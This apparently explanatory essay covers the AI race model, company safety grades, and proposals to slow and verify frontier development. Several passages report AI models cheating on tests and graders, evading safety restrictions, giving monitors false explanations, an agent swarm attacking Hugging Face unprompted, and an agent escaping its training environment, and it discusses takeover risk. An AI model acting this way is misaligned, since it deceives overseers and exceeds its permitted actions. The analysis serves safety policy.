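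The argument about institutions is weakest inside the labs. A hospital has to train staff, satisfy regulators and protect patients before it relies on a new system. Anthropic can give a new model to its researchers as soon as it is ready, months before customers get it, and those researchers are unusually willing to change how they work. AI may therefore transform AI research first, even if Kapoor and his colleagues are right about the rest of the economy. Their argument is also little reassurance about Christiano's forecast, since a system that escaped human control would not need businesses to adopt it.

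## How does the competition affect safety?

Precautions take time, so a company that fears losing the race has a reason to take fewer of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a small mathematical model. The model helps identify the conditions that make a race more dangerous, but it is too simple to predict what any company will do.

### A model of the race

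In one model of the race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

If the leading team is 0.1 ahead in capability and its rival puts no effort into safety, the leader wins only by keeping its own safety level below 0.1, which leaves about a 90% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, it can win with a safety level of about 0.5, and the risk falls to 50%. A narrow lead can therefore make a brilliant team more dangerous than a mediocre team that is far ahead.

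A rival would be willing to take no precautions only if it hated losing. The model represents this as enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the lead. Winning that way is worth s minus the lead, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s is the lead divided by e, so the leader can choose that safety level without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, the 0.1 or 0.5 above. When e is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2.

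The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity between them raise the risk, and so, less obviously, does information about rivals' progress. A team that knows a rival is just behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead, but it has less to gain from doing so if it knows nothing about its rivals. In November 2026, the best AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were only a few points apart on a public index. A close and visible contest like this is one of the most dangerous kinds in the model.

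But the model reduces the competition to a single race with one winner, whereas real companies release one AI system after another and can learn from small accidents. It also assumes that safety work only slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A coding agent that deletes its users' files will not sell well, so competition encourages companies to fix that fault, but it gives them much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe that customers do not foresee.

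Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as giving all teams the same enmity and ignoring uncertainty about how safe a project is. The second simplification matters most in practice, because no company knows how safe its own project is.

### How the companies' precautions compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, contains the latest independent safety grades for AI companies. Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June. The "existential safety" grade covers a company's plans for preventing extreme outcomes such as losing control of its AI.

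| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety | Praise from reviewers | Criticism from reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ | Detailed definitions, thresholds and risk levels | Weakened its promise to pause |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | Broad testing for risks | Leaders can overrule the safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Framework now covers manipulation and internal use | Unclear who can stop a release |
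| Meta | D+ | C− | F | Strong analysis of possible threats | Undisclosed thresholds, and no board power over releases |
| xAI | F | D | F | Some useful thresholds | Nobody has clear authority to act on them |

A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. All five companies have one, but few of their thresholds are numerical, so outsiders cannot easily tell when a company's model has crossed one.

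The companies' reports on individual models also differ. Reviewers praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. Google DeepMind's reports gave less detail, Meta left out tests of manipulation, and xAI published no data on its models' ability to do AI research. No company ran trials on its flagship model to measure how much it would help someone cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work.

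The strongest evidence for the race model is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to stop development if their models approached certain dangers. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky system without similar safeguards. A reviewer objected to the principle that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Each company can therefore take fewer precautions if a rival is careless, much as the teams do in the model.

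The grades fit the simple story less well in another respect, because the companies with the best AI models also take the most care. The race model allows for this, because when each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take larger risks as their only way to win. Money is a more ordinary explanation, since rich companies can hire large safety teams, but Meta and xAI are also rich.

The institute that issued the grades campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and its reviewers relied mostly on public documents and the companies' own answers, which they could not verify. A low grade can therefore result from poor disclosure as well as poor practice. The index also omits Safe Superintelligence, although that company was founded to put safety first.

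Two newer measures test models instead of companies. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how safely models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Both help someone choose a model, but neither covers what companies do with unreleased models.

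### What employees say about unreleased models

For a November Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models.

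Her sources said that more capable models get better at earning high scores by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. They said these models also reveal less of their reasoning, and that some invent a harmless explanation for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had already delayed one model's pretraining to improve security.

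Two dozen anonymous sources show that serious doubts exist, but not how common they are among thousands of employees, especially since alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter. However, neither company denied in its reply that its internal models had been hard to control. Anthropic is also right about internal use, which makes the problem harder because AI companies now use their newest models to help build the next ones. A model can therefore do damage, or influence its successor, without reaching a customer.

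### Why training might lead to a loss of control

Paul Christiano expects a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia, one reason is his worry that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the difference.

Suppose a model is given a programming task it cannot do. An honest failure scores 0, a success or an undetected cheat scores 1, and a cheat that the grader catches scores −1. If the grader catches a fraction p of cheats, cheating scores (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average. Training will encourage the model to cheat whenever the grader catches fewer than half of its attempts. The developer could lower the score for a caught cheat to −9, and cheating would then score better than an honest failure only if the grader caught fewer than one in ten. But a more capable model is harder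 to catch, and punishing only the cheats that the grader notices also teaches the model to hide them.

A model that cheats on programming tests is still far from one that takes over. To take over, the model would need to pursue high scores in many situations, plan over long periods, and recognise that people who might correct it are obstacles. Christiano argues that training pushes models in this direction and that developers may not notice in time.

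*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, last summer. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the site, which had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack into the system that graded it. The attack injured no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

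Amodei nevertheless thinks developers can solve the problem in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the danger depends on how carefully companies train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. "With the right choices, we can make them very small," he writes of the risks. Current models also give researchers far more to study than those of 2023, which could not deceive anyone in a sustained way. AI can do some of the work too, as it did in Anthropic's August experiment with small models.

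In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this conclusion without arguing for it. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but does not think good practice alone will be enough for superintelligence. Researchers can fix a fault in a current model because they can usually tell whether the fix worked. Once a model can mislead its examiners, a good test result may show only that it can produce the answers they are looking for. The two sides disagree mainly about whether methods that work on current models will still work when people can no longer check the results. Nobody can settle that in advance, and even Amodei's optimism depends on companies having more time.

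### Proposals to slow down

Three proposals for limiting the race have had the most attention.

| Proposal | What companies would do | When the limit would ease | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Stop trying to build superintelligence | After broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support | Not specified |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Keep improving models, but more slowly | As safety work catches up | Outside evaluators working inside each company |
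| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Keep models below agreed levels of capability | As safeguards and human abilities improve | Not specified |

The Future of Life Institute organised the October 2025 statement, which many prominent AI scientists signed. The institute's safety index also counts whether a company has endorsed the statement, so it partly grades companies on whether they agree with the institute. The statement sets a clear goal but leaves open how governments would enforce a ban or recognise superintelligence before someone had built it.

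By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three said that several companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop together on terms that everyone could verify, and no company promised to go first.

Amodei went further in September. He argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that safety research needs time to catch up, though he rejects a complete halt. His plan is to give evaluators the same access as employees, then have companies in democratic countries adopt common standards and limits, and finally try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic adopted the first step without waiting for its rivals.

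In November he added proposals for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent fully automatic self-improvement. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are modest but not trivial. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a rival that kept working would gain about 30% in six weeks, or about 70% if the pace has doubled.

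Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training. It said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

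The proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check it or include a penalty. OpenAI's founders suggested a cap in 2023, but the company has not proposed a number in the three years since.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three American bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. None of the bills had become law by early December.

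### The case against slowing down

Some critics accept that the race is dangerous but do not want its leaders to set the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can make AI more harmful. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. A limit agreed among the leaders could preserve their lead and keep newcomers out. This is a good argument for letting a public regulator decide, but not against slowing down.

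Limits could also concentrate power. Altman and Brockman write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent such concentration. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that a future is safer if power is widely distributed, and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports his worry that a handful of companies or people will control AI. Mark Zuckerberg makes a similar case for giving everyone access. The danger would be greatest if companies kept their best models for internal use, as some insiders have suggested to Axios. The public would be safer from misuse, but a few companies would have abilities that nobody else could match or inspect.

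The other main objection is that slowing down helps less careful rivals. In the race model, a leader that slows down until its lead falls from 0.5 to 0.1 must either cut its safety level to about 0.1 or let the rival win. Amodei uses a version of this argument against a pause, since he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In the safety index, DeepSeek received an F and Alibaba a D−, but xAI and Mistral, which are based outside China, also received Fs, so the least careful rival may be a company that a democratic government can regulate.

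The objection is much weaker if everyone slows down together. The leader then keeps its lead, and researchers have time to find precautions that slow development less, a possibility the model does not include. Mowshowitz also agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can restrain China in other ways, such as restricting chip exports.

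Delay also harms people. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean many more deaths. Those deaths would have to be weighed against how much the extra year lowered the risk of catastrophe, and nobody can estimate either number well.

Mowshowitz has a different objection to Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei's idea is that a successful company makes others want to copy its good safety practices. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz thinks the strategy isn't worth the faster race if even the best company's precautions are inadequate.

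### What would make an agreement checkable?

Companies will keep an agreement to slow down only if they can tell whether their rivals are keeping it too, so the agreement must limit something outsiders can measure.

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to monitor, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres. But algorithms keep getting more efficient. At the recent rate, a lab under a fixed compute cap could, after one year, train a model that would have needed three times as much compute when the cap was set. After two years, it could train one that would have needed nine times as much. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady.

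OpenAI prefers to limit perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Evaluators could test every company's models on the same secret text, so nobody could train on it. But reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of text, so a company could respect a perplexity limit and still build something much more dangerous. Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable models are relative to people, which perplexity does not measure. Publishing the scores would also let each company see exactly how close its rivals are, and in the race model that information raises the risk.

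A rule about how companies use their models, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, is easier to define, but outsiders have almost no way to tell whether a company is following it. Someone inside the company would have to check the records of which model did what. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators he proposes to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would examine the training process as well as the finished model, and report incidents.

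The evaluators would also need to be independent. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their external testers, as the Future of Life Institute notes, and a tester who depends on a company for income may hesitate to criticise it. Evaluators also need to be free to publish their findings. Anthropic redacted so much of METR's October study that rivals deciding whether to slow down would have had to take the study's conclusion on trust. Evaluators could give the full evidence to a regulator and publish only what does not help competitors.

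The American government has started to require some of this. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Agreement with China is much further off. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, but it would not let either country inspect the other's training runs.
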